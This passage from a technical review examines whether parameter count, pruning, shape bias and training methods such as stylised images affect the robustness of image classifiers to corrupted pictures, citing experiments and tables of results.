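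An earlier experiment showed that fixed stripe filters alone are not enough to improve robustness. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) built two V1 front ends for ResNet-18. They drew the filter properties for one from measurements of primate cells, and for the other evenly and independently from the same range. On corrupted pictures, the biological version was 7.85% more accurate in relative terms than the ordinary ResNet-18. The even version was 8.72% less accurate than the biological one, slightly below the ordinary network.

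The biological version did better than the even version on all 15 corruptions and marginally better on clean pictures. Barbulescu and colleagues reject the explanation that the biological version blurs the image, because both versions have similar numbers of filters for fine stripes. They suggest that the versions differ in which filters most influence the later layers. In the even version, these include many filters whose combination of stripe width and size is rare in V1. Two constraints of the same general form can therefore have opposite effects on robustness, and only a test on corrupted images shows which will help.

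### Cellular automata with 9,800 parameters

Neural cellular automata are among the smallest networks in this area of research. They treat the image as a grid of cells, each with a short list of numbers. Every cell uses the same small learned rule at every step to update its numbers based on those of its neighbours. Information spreads across the grid as the steps repeat. This design takes locality and weight sharing further than an ordinary CNN, which has different weights in each layer.

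Guichard and Nichele (2026), in *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels*, trained a neural cellular automaton on MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each cell holds 16 numbers: one for the image, ten for the possible digits and five for intermediate results. They compared it with three other networks of the same size, about 9,800 parameters. Over 100 training runs, the automaton reached 80% accuracy with about four examples per digit, while the others needed ten or eleven. With one example per digit, one of the other three, a feed-forward network, did better than the automaton.

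Guichard and Nichele also tested the networks on shrunken digits surrounded by extra background. The automaton was the most accurate at 75% and 50% of the original size. At 25%, where a digit fits into 7 by 7 pixels, they found no clear difference between the networks. The automaton's intermediate values picked out edges and crossings similarly at full and half size. They think this is because a purely local rule cannot memorise where things are in the whole image.

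This experiment compares designs of equal size, so it does not show that a small network beats a large one. The networks also use different amounts of compute, because the automaton repeats its rule dozens of times per image and only one of the other networks is also recurrent. Guichard and Nichele write that they did not aim to prove the automaton superior and that MNIST is structurally simple. Its digits have no texture, colour or cluttered background, which most of the ImageNet tests change. ImageNet is also a much larger problem. The last layer of a ResNet-50, which turns 2,048 features into scores for 1,000 classes, has over 200 times as many weights as the whole automaton.

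Researchers have also used the idea to extend large networks that classify natural images. In *AdaNCA*, Xu, Zhang and Süsstrunk (2024) inserted cellular automata between the layers of four vision transformers and tested them on ImageNet. This added less than 3% to the parameter count and raised accuracy under some adversarial attacks by more than 10 points. They report consistent gains on eight robustness benchmarks, including corrupted images, and attribute them to the automata rather than to the extra parameters or compute. Part of the benefit may come from training, during which a random selection of cells skips each update and the number of steps varies.

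### Six ways to prune a network

Pruning removes individual weights by setting them permanently to zero. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights keeps 560,000 at 95% sparsity. Pruning doesn't change the layers or the connections between layers, so it isolates the effect of parameter count better than comparing two designs does.

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, asked whether a pruned network could match a full one on both clean and corrupted pictures. They compared six methods of three types:

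- Traditional pruning. Fine-tuning trains the full network, removes weights once and trains the remainder a little longer. Gradual magnitude pruning removes weights throughout training.
- Rewinding. The full network trains to the end and loses some of its weights. In weight rewinding, the others return to the values they had early in training and train again, and the cycle repeats. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the trained values and restarts only the learning-rate schedule.
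- Pruning at initialisation. Edge-popup leaves the weights at their random starting values and uses the training images to decide which ones to remove. Biprop is similar but also reduces each remaining weight to one of two values.

Rewinding and pruning at initialisation are known as lottery-ticket methods, after the hypothesis that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that could perform the task alone. The group applied all six methods to five CNNs at sparsities of 50, 60, 80, 90 and 95%, with five training runs for each combination, producing 750 pruned networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C.

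In these experiments, deleting most of a network's weights could make it more robust, depending on the pruning method. Traditional pruning made the networks less robust than the full ones, especially at high sparsity. Rewinding gave moderate gains on both clean and corrupted images. Pruning at initialisation gave the largest gains on corrupted images, even where clean accuracy was slightly below that of the full network.

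To check whether the gains extended beyond the 15 corruptions, Diffenderfer and colleagues added regular wave patterns to the test pictures. A coarse wave changes the brightness of broad areas, while a fine one changes it from pixel to pixel. They measured the error for each wave separately to map which patterns a network is sensitive to. For an eight-layer CNN with 80% of its weights removed, pruning at initialisation lowered the error for nearly all waves, by up to 50 percentage points. Rewinding gave mild to moderate improvements over much of the range, and traditional pruning raised the error for some waves by 10 points.

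Differences between the methods may explain why lottery-ticket pruning worked better. Traditional pruning removes weights from a trained network that relies on all of them, and the remaining weights have limited time to adjust. This can restore accuracy on clean pictures, which training rewards, without restoring it on corrupted ones. Rewinding gives the remaining weights much more training in the sparse network. Pruning at initialisation doesn't tune the values of the weights, which may keep the network from fitting fine details of the training pictures. These explanations fit the results, but the six-way comparison doesn't isolate any one cause. Diffenderfer and colleagues could rule out the simple explanation that the gains came from reducing the weights to two values, because edge-popup also improved robustness without doing this.

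In the paper's best-known result, an ensemble of pruned networks reached 96.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 92.75% on CIFAR-10-C, a record at the time. This result should not be credited to pruning alone, because the networks were also trained with strong augmentation, and the system chose among them by comparing the test images with differently augmented training images. Pruning kept the ensemble small, since two to six networks at 95% sparsity together have 10 to 30% as many weights as one full network.

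### Contrary results and the size of the starting network

Earlier studies had found that pruning harms robustness. According to Diffenderfer and colleagues, Hooker's group applied gradual magnitude pruning to a ResNet-50 and found that accuracy on ImageNet-C images fell by as much as 40%, while clean accuracy remained high. Liebenwein's group reported similar harm for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C.

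Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest that these groups used unsuitable pruning methods or started with networks that were too small. The choice of method is a good explanation for the ResNet-50 result, because gradual magnitude pruning also did badly in Diffenderfer and colleagues' experiments. It is less convincing for the ResNet-20, because one of the methods used there came from the paper that introduced learning-rate rewinding. Size is a better explanation for that result, since a ResNet-20 has only about 0.27 million parameters before pruning.

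Their own results also show that, at high sparsity, networks pruned at initialisation were more robust when they began as larger versions of the same architecture. Smaller starting networks still benefited from pruning, but could not lose as many weights. The favourable results in this comparison come from CIFAR-10. The ResNet-50 result comes from ImageNet, which has 100 times as many classes and much larger images, so a network may need weights there that it could lose on CIFAR-10.

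### Parameters needed during training

If a network is still robust at 95% sparsity, its predictions do not require the weights that pruning removed, but training may still have needed them. Weight rewinding has to train the full network before it can identify which weights to keep, and then has to repeat the training after each cut. If every round removed a fifth of the remaining weights, reaching 95% sparsity would take 14 rounds, so the final network would need little storage but a lot of computation to produce.

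Edge-popup makes the distinction even clearer, because training does not change the random weights and only selects which ones to keep. In a network of 10 million weights, the method has to find a good set of 500,000, and a larger network offers more possible sets. By the usual definition of a parameter as a learned weight, the finished network has hardly any parameters, but its training depended on all 10 million weights.

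To show that the extra weights are needed during training, one would also have to train a small, unpruned network with the same recipe and as many weights as the pruned network keeps. The main comparison in *A Winning Hand* does not settle this because its baseline is the full network. Results for unpruned networks, such as the DeiTs that Morrison and colleagues compared, suggest that the small one would do worse on corrupted images. If the same holds for the CNNs in the pruning experiments, a designer who wants a small, robust network should start with a large one and prune it by a lottery-ticket method.

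## Whether smaller networks rely more on shape

Pruning can remove most of a network's weights without making it less robust, but that leaves open which cues the smaller network uses. The idea that smaller networks rely more on shape could mean any of the following:

- Some small network relies more on shape than some larger one. A single pair is enough to prove this.
- Networks with fewer parameters tend to rely more on shape. The best place to look for such a trend is within one design built at several sizes.
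- Removing parameters makes a network rely more on shape. Testing this requires changing the number of weights and keeping everything else the same.

Single pairs are easy to find. DeiT-Tiny had a slightly higher shape bias than ResNet-50 with a fifth of the parameters, though the gap was small enough to be noise. A much clearer pair comes from Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, who tested 43 published models. The transformer ViT-S/16 has 22 million parameters and a shape bias of 38.1%, while ResNet-152 has 60 million and 19.7%. Inception-v3, a CNN with about 27 million parameters, scored 28.5%, so the smaller network need not be a transformer. (The group's table lists Inception-v3 among the transformers, apparently by mistake.)

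Pairs in which the larger network relies more on shape are just as common. ViT-L/16, with 304 million parameters, scored 54.4%, far above every small CNN. But networks with different designs usually also differed in training, so such pairs are poor evidence about the effect of size.

### Shape bias at several sizes of one design

Heinert and colleagues measured shape bias on cue-conflict images, which combine the outline of one class with the texture of another. Each row of the table lists one design's models from smallest to largest. The parameter counts are approximate, and for CLIP they cover only the image encoder.

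| Design | Parameters (M) | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 34, 50, 101, 152 | 12, 22, 26, 45, 60 | 14.3, 15.6, 16.5, 18.1, 19.7 |
| VGG-11, 13, 16, 19 | 133, 133, 138, 144 | 10.5, 10.9, 10.7, 12.4 |
| ViT-S, B, L | 22, 86, 304 | 38.1, 45.5, 54.4 |
| Swin-T, S, B, L | 28, 50, 88, 197 | 20.2, 32.1, 32.1, 36.3 |
| ConvFormer-S18, S36, M36, B36 | 27, 40, 57, 100 | 27.1, 28.1, 26.3, 27.7 |
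| CLIP ResNets, five sizes | 38, 56, 87, 168, 420 | 20.7, 24.6, 25.0, 31.7, 36.6 |

Shape bias rises in 16 of the 19 steps to a larger model, stays level in one and falls in two. If smaller networks relied more on shape, shape bias would fall in most of these steps.

The trend is stronger in some designs than in others. Each step between ResNets adds 0.9 to 1.6 points, which is about one standard error or less with roughly 1,200 test images. ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 differ by 5.4 points, or about 3.5 standard errors (2.7 if only 60% of the answers match either cue). The VGGs have nearly equal parameter counts and differ mainly in depth. ConvFormer, which keeps a transformer's general layout but replaces attention with convolution, shows no trend.

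Heinert and colleagues also observe that more accurate networks tend to have more shape bias. They find this reasonable because even a network with little capacity can pick up texture from a small patch of the image, whereas shape is less local and harder to extract. If they are right, smaller networks are unlikely to rely more on shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same five ResNet designs in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They report shape biases of 23.7, 26.0, 22.2, 28.7 and 29.4%, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. ResNet-50 interrupts the rise with the lowest score, but the two largest networks again score highest. The levels differ considerably between the two groups' results, possibly because of different weights or image preparation. The largest difference is for Inception-v3, which scores 50.4% in Kim and colleagues' tests and 28.5% in those of Heinert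 and colleagues. Because of these differences, only comparisons within one group's results can reveal an effect of size.

Pinto and colleagues report the share of all cue-conflict images that a model labels by shape. Unlike shape bias, this share counts answers that match neither cue as wrong, so a model can also score higher by recognising more of these images.

| Design | Smallest model | Largest model |
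|---|---|---|
| BiT | 31.1% at 25M | 37.2% at 936M |
| ConvNeXt | 30.6% at 88M | 37.0% at 348M |
| ViT | 30.8% at 86M | 47.2% at 304M |
| Swin | 27.0% at 87M | 30.1% at 195M |

This share is higher for the largest model than for the smallest in every design, and its rank correlation with parameter count across all 13 models is +0.66. Within BiT, the share falls once as size increases, from 35.5% at 232 million parameters to 32.6% at 387 million, but that drop is only about one and a half standard errors. The gap between the largest and smallest models is by far the widest for the ViTs, at 16 points. For BiT it is only six points, although the largest model has 37 times as many parameters as the smallest.

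*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025) examines vision-language models in which a language model answers questions about what an image encoder has processed. Heinert and colleagues cite its finding that such a model tends to have more shape bias than its image encoder alone. However, shape bias does not track the size of the language model. The CLIP models in the table have no large language model attached, and their trend concerns the image encoder.

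Patch size can matter more than parameter count here too. Two CLIP transformers with nearly the same number of parameters score 56.4% with 32-pixel patches and 47.1% with 16-pixel patches. CLIP's ViT-L/14, which is over three times as large, scores 59.2%, only 2.8 points more than the smaller model with 32-pixel patches.

### Different training at the same size

In 2020, Hermann and colleagues compared how augmentation, training objective and architecture affect a network's preference for texture. Architecture and the choice among objectives that need no labels had small but statistically significant effects, and all of these networks still chose texture most of the time. Augmentation had a much larger effect. When the group cropped the training images less tightly and added colour distortion, noise and blur, the networks chose shape most of the time.

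A tight crop often cuts off an object's outline but leaves plenty of its surface, so training on such crops rewards a network for using texture. Hermann and colleagues recovered an image's shape class from the internal values of networks that classified images by texture, which means these networks could represent shape but made little use of it in their final classifications.

Later results show how much training can change the score when network size stays the same. Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture and found shape biases from 16.4 to 73.8%. The lowest was for a network trained without labels with the DINO method, and the highest was for one trained against large adversarial perturbations. This 57-point range is about ten times the difference that either group measured between the smallest and largest ResNets.

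Heinert and colleagues changed shape bias even more by altering the training images. They trained copies of ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet pictures cut into shuffled squares, and separate copies on pictures given the style of paintings. Shape bias was 7.1% for the ResNet trained on shuffled pictures and 82.5% for the one trained on stylised pictures. For the transformer, the figures were 15.3% and 93.8%. The choice of training images made a difference of more than 75 points for both models. When both were trained on the same kind of pictures, the transformer's shape bias was 8 to 11 points higher, which could come from its design or from having almost twice as many parameters.

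Training data can also determine which cue matters for ordinary pictures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50s on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial and satellite pictures. Breaking up shapes did the most harm to the networks trained on photographs, while smoothing away texture did the most harm to the aerial and satellite networks. The medical networks depended more on colour, except on a set of chest X-rays that had no colour. Fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above, so relying on texture may be the right solution there.

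### Fewer weights, active units or bits

None of these training experiments removes parameters. BagNets, the ResNet-50s with a capped receptive field, come closer to doing so because the cap requires replacing many 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which have a ninth of the weights.

Kim and colleagues tested BagNets on white outlines against a black background, using a score that runs from near 0 to 1. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.563, while BagNets with views limited to 33, 17 and 9 pixels scored 0.239, 0.100 and 0.052. The BagNets have fewer weights and make almost no use of shape, but this is probably due to their narrow view rather than their lower parameter count.

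Research on activation sparsity seems to suggest that smaller networks rely more on shape, but this sparsity leaves the number of weights unchanged. For each picture, only the most strongly active units in each layer pass on their values. The rest are set to zero, but their weights can still contribute to the next picture. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested networks with different degrees of this sparsity. Shape bias rose as fewer units remained active, but the networks became no better at recognising an object from the arrangement of its parts.

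Quantisation also makes a network smaller, but by storing each weight in fewer bits rather than deleting any. A weight stored in 2 bits can take only four values. Kim and colleagues quantised several ResNets in steps from 32 bits to 2 and found that the networks' cue-conflict shape bias rose as clean accuracy fell. When the group tested shape and texture separately, the networks got worse at using both, so the higher score alone doesn't show that compression makes a network rely on shape.

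The evidence therefore does not support the causal claim. A direct test would prune the same trained network to several sizes, retrain each version equally and measure how much each one uses shape. It would need a measure other than the usual shape-bias ratio, because the quantisation result shows that a network can have a high shape bias without being good at recognising shapes.

### Faults in the cue-conflict test

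Critics object to several parts of the test, starting with the images. Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer, which is meant to take only the texture from the second picture, can also copy colours, contours and parts of outlines. For example, a picture of a boat given the texture of a chair may contain recognisable parts of the chair.

Kim and colleagues compared how well models recognised each class from the style-transfer images with how well they recognised it from silhouettes and edge drawings. Success on the shape cue was related mainly to success on edge drawings, and hardly at all to success on silhouettes. Success on the texture cue was also related to these measures of shape. A "shape" answer may therefore require only a few local edges, and a "texture" answer may partly depend on shape.

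The texture also covers the whole picture, including the background, whereas the shape occupies only part of it. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture in networks that add up evidence from all positions. Doshi and colleagues support this argument with results from 86 models. When they removed the texture outside the object but left its outline unchanged, shape bias rose across the models by about as much as it did with training on stylised images.

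The human comparison has problems too. In the original experiment, people answered by clicking on icons that looked like silhouettes, which could have encouraged them to answer by shape. When Kim and colleagues later asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images, the participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. People may have shown such a high shape bias in the original study partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

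The formula also fails to reflect how often a model identifies either the shape or the texture. A model that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that gets 80% and 20% right. The score is based only on the test's 16 categories. If an ImageNet network's best guess is "rabbit", which is not one of those categories, and its second is "cat", the test records the answer as "cat".

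With all 1,000 ImageNet classes allowed, the CNNs tested by Kim and colleagues named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. The second adjustment, which restricts the list of classes, raised these figures to 20% and 30%. Much of the apparent use of shape therefore comes from guesses that the networks would not have made with all classes allowed.

### What happens when one cue disappears

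Instead of making cues compete, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories and changed them in four ways:

- Cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares, which disrupts the overall shape.
- Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts of the object. The group calls this suppressing local shape.
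- Smoothing fine detail with a filter that preserves strong edges, which reduces texture.
- Converting the picture to grey.

Twenty people took the same test, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each network kept. It leaves out the grey pictures.

| Observer or network | Parameters (M) | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture |
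|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 5.4 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 25.6 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 25.6 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 28.6 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 |
| EfficientNet | 30.0 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 |
| ViT | 86.6 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIP ViT | 86.6 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept almost 80% of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, but only 28% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and mainly rely on local shape. With modern training, the same network kept more than twice as much accuracy after the finer shuffle.

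MobileNetV3, the smallest network, lost the most accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle, more likely because it is fragile in general than because small networks rely more on local shape. It also lost more than any other network when the group smoothed the texture, shuffled the coarse grid or removed the colour. Size doesn't fully explain the losses from the 6 by 6 shuffle either, since EfficientNet lost almost as much with over five times as many parameters, and the two ResNet-50s differ by 34 points at the same size.

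The shuffling results can also be read differently. Heinert and colleagues use accuracy on shuffled pictures to measure how well a network recognises texture, because small pieces preserve an object's surface but not its form. On their reading, the modern ResNet-50 kept more accuracy because it was better at using texture, while on Burgert and colleagues' reading, it had become less dependent on local shape. Both can be true, and the test alone cannot distinguish between them.

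Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them, and that shuffling creates artificial block edges. Some modern training methods cut or mask parts of pictures, so some networks may have been trained on similarly disrupted pictures. The choice of photographs could also favour one design, because the group selected most of them for how confidently a ResNet-50 recognised them. The results are good evidence that smoothing away texture does little damage to a basic CNN's performance, but weaker evidence about which cues it uses instead.

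### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate images. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, are easy to recognise by shape and appear as white outlines on black. The other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, have a distinctive texture and appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

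The score uses the position of the correct class in the model's complete list of guesses. If r₁, r₂, …, r_N are these positions for the N shape images, then

shape sensitivity = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) / N

If a model ranks the correct class first for one outline, second for another and fourth for a third, its shape sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or 0.58. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way from the texture images. A model can score highly on both, which is impossible with the cue-conflict ratio.

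Heinert and colleagues also test each cue separately, but they keep a ratio. They reduce texture by spreading colours along edges and very little across them. For the texture test, they divide the picture into 32 irregular cells and fill each with a random piece of the original. If S and T are a network's accuracies on the two sets, and s and t are the averages of these accuracies over all the models, then

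cue-decomposition shape bias = (S/s) / (S/s + T/t)

A score above 0.5 means a network does relatively better with shape than the average model. The table compares the two groups' measures for the five ResNets.

| Network | Cue-conflict shape bias, Heinert (%) | Cue-decomposition shape bias | Shape sensitivity, Kim | Texture sensitivity, Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 14.3 | 0.374 | 0.574 | 0.567 |
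| ResNet-34 | 15.6 | 0.329 | 0.568 | 0.564 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.5 | 0.300 | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-101 | 18.1 | 0.363 | 0.659 | 0.530 |
| ResNet-152 | 19.7 | 0.375 | 0.638 | 0.518 |

The values rise steadily in the first column but not in the others. ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 have practically the same cue-decomposition score, although ResNet-152 recognised more of the pictures without texture (34.8% against 30.7%) and more of those without shape (86.4% against 76.3%). The score does not show this improvement because it is a ratio.

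The CLIP ResNets show the same thing more clearly. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy rises from 55.7% to 71.1% on shape pictures and from 72.3% to 91.9% on texture pictures, while the cue-decomposition score stays at about 0.53. The larger model uses shape better but doesn't rely on it more relative to texture. For the ViTs, both the score and accuracy on shape pictures rise with size.

In Kim and colleagues' results, the three smaller ResNets have nearly the same shape sensitivity, and the two larger ones score higher. The larger versions of Swin and of CMT, which mixes convolution with attention, also score higher than the smaller ones. Only ViT shows the reverse, with shape sensitivity falling from 0.746 for the small version to 0.719 for the base version. Its texture sensitivity falls too, so the small ViT is slightly more sensitive to both shape and texture rather than more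 reliant on shape.

Kim and colleagues suggest that CNNs with wider receptive fields use shape better. Across their CNNs, the rank correlation between receptive field and shape sensitivity is 0.94. Parameter count tracks shape sensitivity less closely, since Inception-v3 scores higher than VGG-19 (0.694 versus 0.613) with about a fifth of the parameters. But receptive field doesn't explain everything either, since it is twice as wide in ResNet-34 as in ResNet-18 and their shape sensitivities are within a point of each other.

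The new test also has weaknesses. The shapes and textures come from different categories, so a model's two scores depend partly on how well it recognizes those categories, such as clocks and strawberries. The white outlines also look unlike ordinary photographs, so augmentation might help a network handle unfamiliar images without making it rely more on shape.

Kim and colleagues defend their test by showing that it responds to various training methods as they expect. They expect adversarial training to leave the preference for shape unchanged, and in their test it does. But Heinert and colleagues cite earlier work that found adversarial training makes CNNs rely more on shape. If that work is right, the result counts against the new test. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 with the highest cue-conflict shape bias of the 32 has the lowest shape sensitivity.

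### Whole objects from the same pieces

An outline may still contain a single detail that identifies the object, such as the hands of a clock. Doshi and colleagues designed a test in which no single piece can identify the object. They used an image generator to make 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another.

The group's configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which a model names both animals correctly. With nine possible animals, guessing would score 1.2%. Making the textures harder to use cannot raise the score by itself, since the two pictures in a pair have identical pieces.

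| Model | Pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|
| BagNet, caps of 9, 17 and 33 pixels | 2.8, 1.4, 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images and captions | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14, trained on images and captions | 77.8 |

The BagNets score near chance, which is evidence that models cannot solve the test by inspecting the joins between pieces. ResNet-50 and the ordinary ViT-B/16 differ by only five of the test's 72 pairs, which could easily be chance. One of the two ViT-B/16 models gets more than three times as many pairs right as the other, a gap far too large to be chance. Neither size nor accuracy can explain this gap, because the two models have similar designs and clean accuracies of 76.4% and 75.0%.

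Doshi and colleagues do not report a trend by size, and their results for small networks are mixed. SigLIP's ViT-B/16 matches EVA-CLIP G/14, which has roughly ten times as many parameters, so a small network with suitable training can be as good at whole-object shape as a very large one. But the small BagNets perform worst of all.

To find out how the better models do it, the group limited which patches could exchange information inside DINOv2. Performance collapsed when they let patches in the middle layers attend only to neighbours one or two patches away, but hardly changed when they blocked these neighbours and allowed only more distant connections. The ordinary ViT-B/16 depended less on distant connections, although its architecture also provides them.

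### Local fragments, training and architecture

The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as shape. *Position*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that standard CNNs consistently favor texture over global shape when the two conflict. It compares cue conflict with cue suppression on simple, tightly controlled images and concludes that most evidence of shape bias comes from local contour fragments. Burgert and colleagues also find that CNNs depend on local fragments, but they describe this as reliance on shape, while *Position* does not accept it as an understanding of shape.

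A more substantial disagreement is about what causes texture bias. *Position* attributes it mainly to the architecture's inductive biases and predicts that better data alone will help little. Burgert and colleagues think training can greatly change which features a CNN uses, and their results with two ResNet-50s support this. But the improvement in that experiment was in handling shuffled squares. Stylised images and adversarial training raised shape bias considerably but brought little or no improvement on the anagram test, which requires the correct arrangement.

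Two ViT-B/16s with similar accuracy scored 23.6% and 77.8% in the anagram results, so training is probably the explanation for transformers. The evidence for architecture is strongest when a CNN and a transformer share their training data. CLIP's developers trained both kinds on the same web images and text. Heinert and colleagues measured a shape bias of 47.1% for CLIP's ViT-B/16, which recognised 83.1% of the pictures with reduced texture. The largest CLIP ResNet, whose image encoder has about five times as many parameters, scored 36.6% and 71.1%. The smaller network relies more on shape here, and its architecture is a much more plausible reason than its size.

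## Whether relying on shape makes a network more robust

A network that recognises objects by their outlines should lose less accuracy under distribution shift than one that relies on textures such as fur or feathers. Noise and heavy compression damage an object's surface more than its outline, and a drawing or a plush toy keeps the outline but replaces the surface.

But shape reliance could also be a by-product of training that makes a network robust in some other way. Even then, a high shape bias would help a buyer identify robust networks if such networks reliably had one.

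### Training on painted photographs

The best-known support for the idea comes from Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that Geirhos and colleagues repainted in styles from a set of 79,434 paintings. Their method turns a photograph into feature maps, rescales each map so that its mean and spread match those of a painting, and converts the maps back into a picture. The outlines mostly remain, but texture no longer indicates the class.

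A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures was more accurate than an ordinary one under almost every distortion the group tried, including random noise and reduced contrast, even though it had not been trained on any of them. Blur was the exception, possibly because paintings contain a lot of fine detail. The group concluded that networks with a higher shape bias are "inherently more robust to many different image distortions".

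They also trained a ResNet-50 on photographs and stylised pictures together, and fine-tuned a copy on photographs alone. Gavrikov later ran the same tests on all these networks. The ImageNet-C column gives average accuracy over 19 corruptions, so higher is better.

| Training images | Shape bias (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
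| Photographs | 21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 36.2 | 24.1 |
| Stylised pictures | 81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 30.1 |
| Both | 33 | 74.6 | 46.9 | 41.6 | 29.7 |
| Both, then photographs | 20 | 76.7 | 43.6 | 38.9 | 26.9 |

The network with by far the highest shape bias is robust in the sense that it loses the smallest share of its accuracy on corrupted images. It keeps 66% of its clean accuracy, compared with 54% for the ordinary network. But its clean accuracy is so low that it is still the least accurate of the four on corrupted images.

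Geirhos and colleagues called the network in the last row Shape-ResNet, yet its shape bias is no higher than the ordinary network's. It still beats the ordinary network on every test in the table. It was also the best of the four at object detection, which requires locating objects as well as naming them, scoring 75.1 against the ordinary network's 70.7. The group thought a shape-based representation explained this gain, but Shape-ResNet improved without a higher shape bias, and the network trained only on stylised pictures had a higher shape bias but scored 70.6. Fine-tuning may have restored the preference for texture while leaving useful shape features that the shape bias score does not detect.

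### Edge maps and painted styles

Stylised pictures differ from photographs in having uninformative texture and a much more varied appearance. Mummadi and colleagues separated these differences by training on edge maps, white outlines on black that remove texture completely but add no variety of style.

The networks were ResNet-18s trained on 25,784 images from 20 ImageNet classes. One trained only on photographs. Each of the others trained first on one kind of altered picture, then on altered pictures and photographs together. All reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so differences in general ability cannot explain the results. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and how many by texture, along with its average accuracy over the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions.

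| Altered pictures in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Applying painting styles to the edge maps raised that accuracy by almost 10 points, although these pictures still contained no natural texture. The most robust network was trained on photographs blended with stylised edge maps, and it gave fewer shape answers than any of the others except the ordinary one. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that varied styles act as strong augmentation and that the increase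 in shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as those from paintings.

Their ranking of the networks by shape depends on counting shape answers. The usual ratio gives a different order but does not support the shape hypothesis overall. By that ratio, the network trained on stylised photographs has a shape bias of 94% (34 of 36 answers) and the edge-map network 75% (46 of 61), which fits the hypothesis because the stylised network is the more robust of the two. However, the edge-map network is no more robust than the ordinary network, despite a far higher shape bias (75% against 22%), and the most robust network has a shape bias of only 63%.

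A better objection is that the networks were trained differently. In the second stage, errors on stylised photographs counted as much as errors on ordinary photographs, but errors on edge maps counted a hundredth as much, because a higher weight reduced clean accuracy. The second stage therefore did much less to preserve what the edge-map network had learned from the altered pictures, though that network kept a strong bias towards shape.

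The group repeated the experiment with other networks and got the same main result. Edge maps lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 0.5 to 7 points in a ResNet-18 with a different kind of normalisation, a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a MobileNetV2. But the blended pictures lost their small lead, as stylised photographs did as well or slightly better.

One further experiment suggests why style variation helps. The group took the network trained on ordinary photographs, froze its convolutional filters and adjusted only the scale and offset that its normalisation layers apply to each feature map. After adjustment on blurred pictures, its accuracy on them rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. Adjusting the same numbers on stylised pictures instead doubled its shape answers, from 63 to 130 out of 400. The existing filters could apparently support both shape-based and robust classification, and the network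 had simply given those features little weight. (This breaks ImageNet-C's rules, but the aim was to find out what the filters could do.)

### Forty-eight networks with one architecture

Mummadi and colleagues produced a counterexample for corruptions, but shape bias might still predict robustness across many training methods or under other kinds of shift. Gavrikov tested this in 2024 on 48 ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet. Fifteen came from one series of adversarial training runs of increasing strength. One used the original training recipe, and the rest used augmentation, stylised pictures, learning without labels, modern recipes or frozen random filters.

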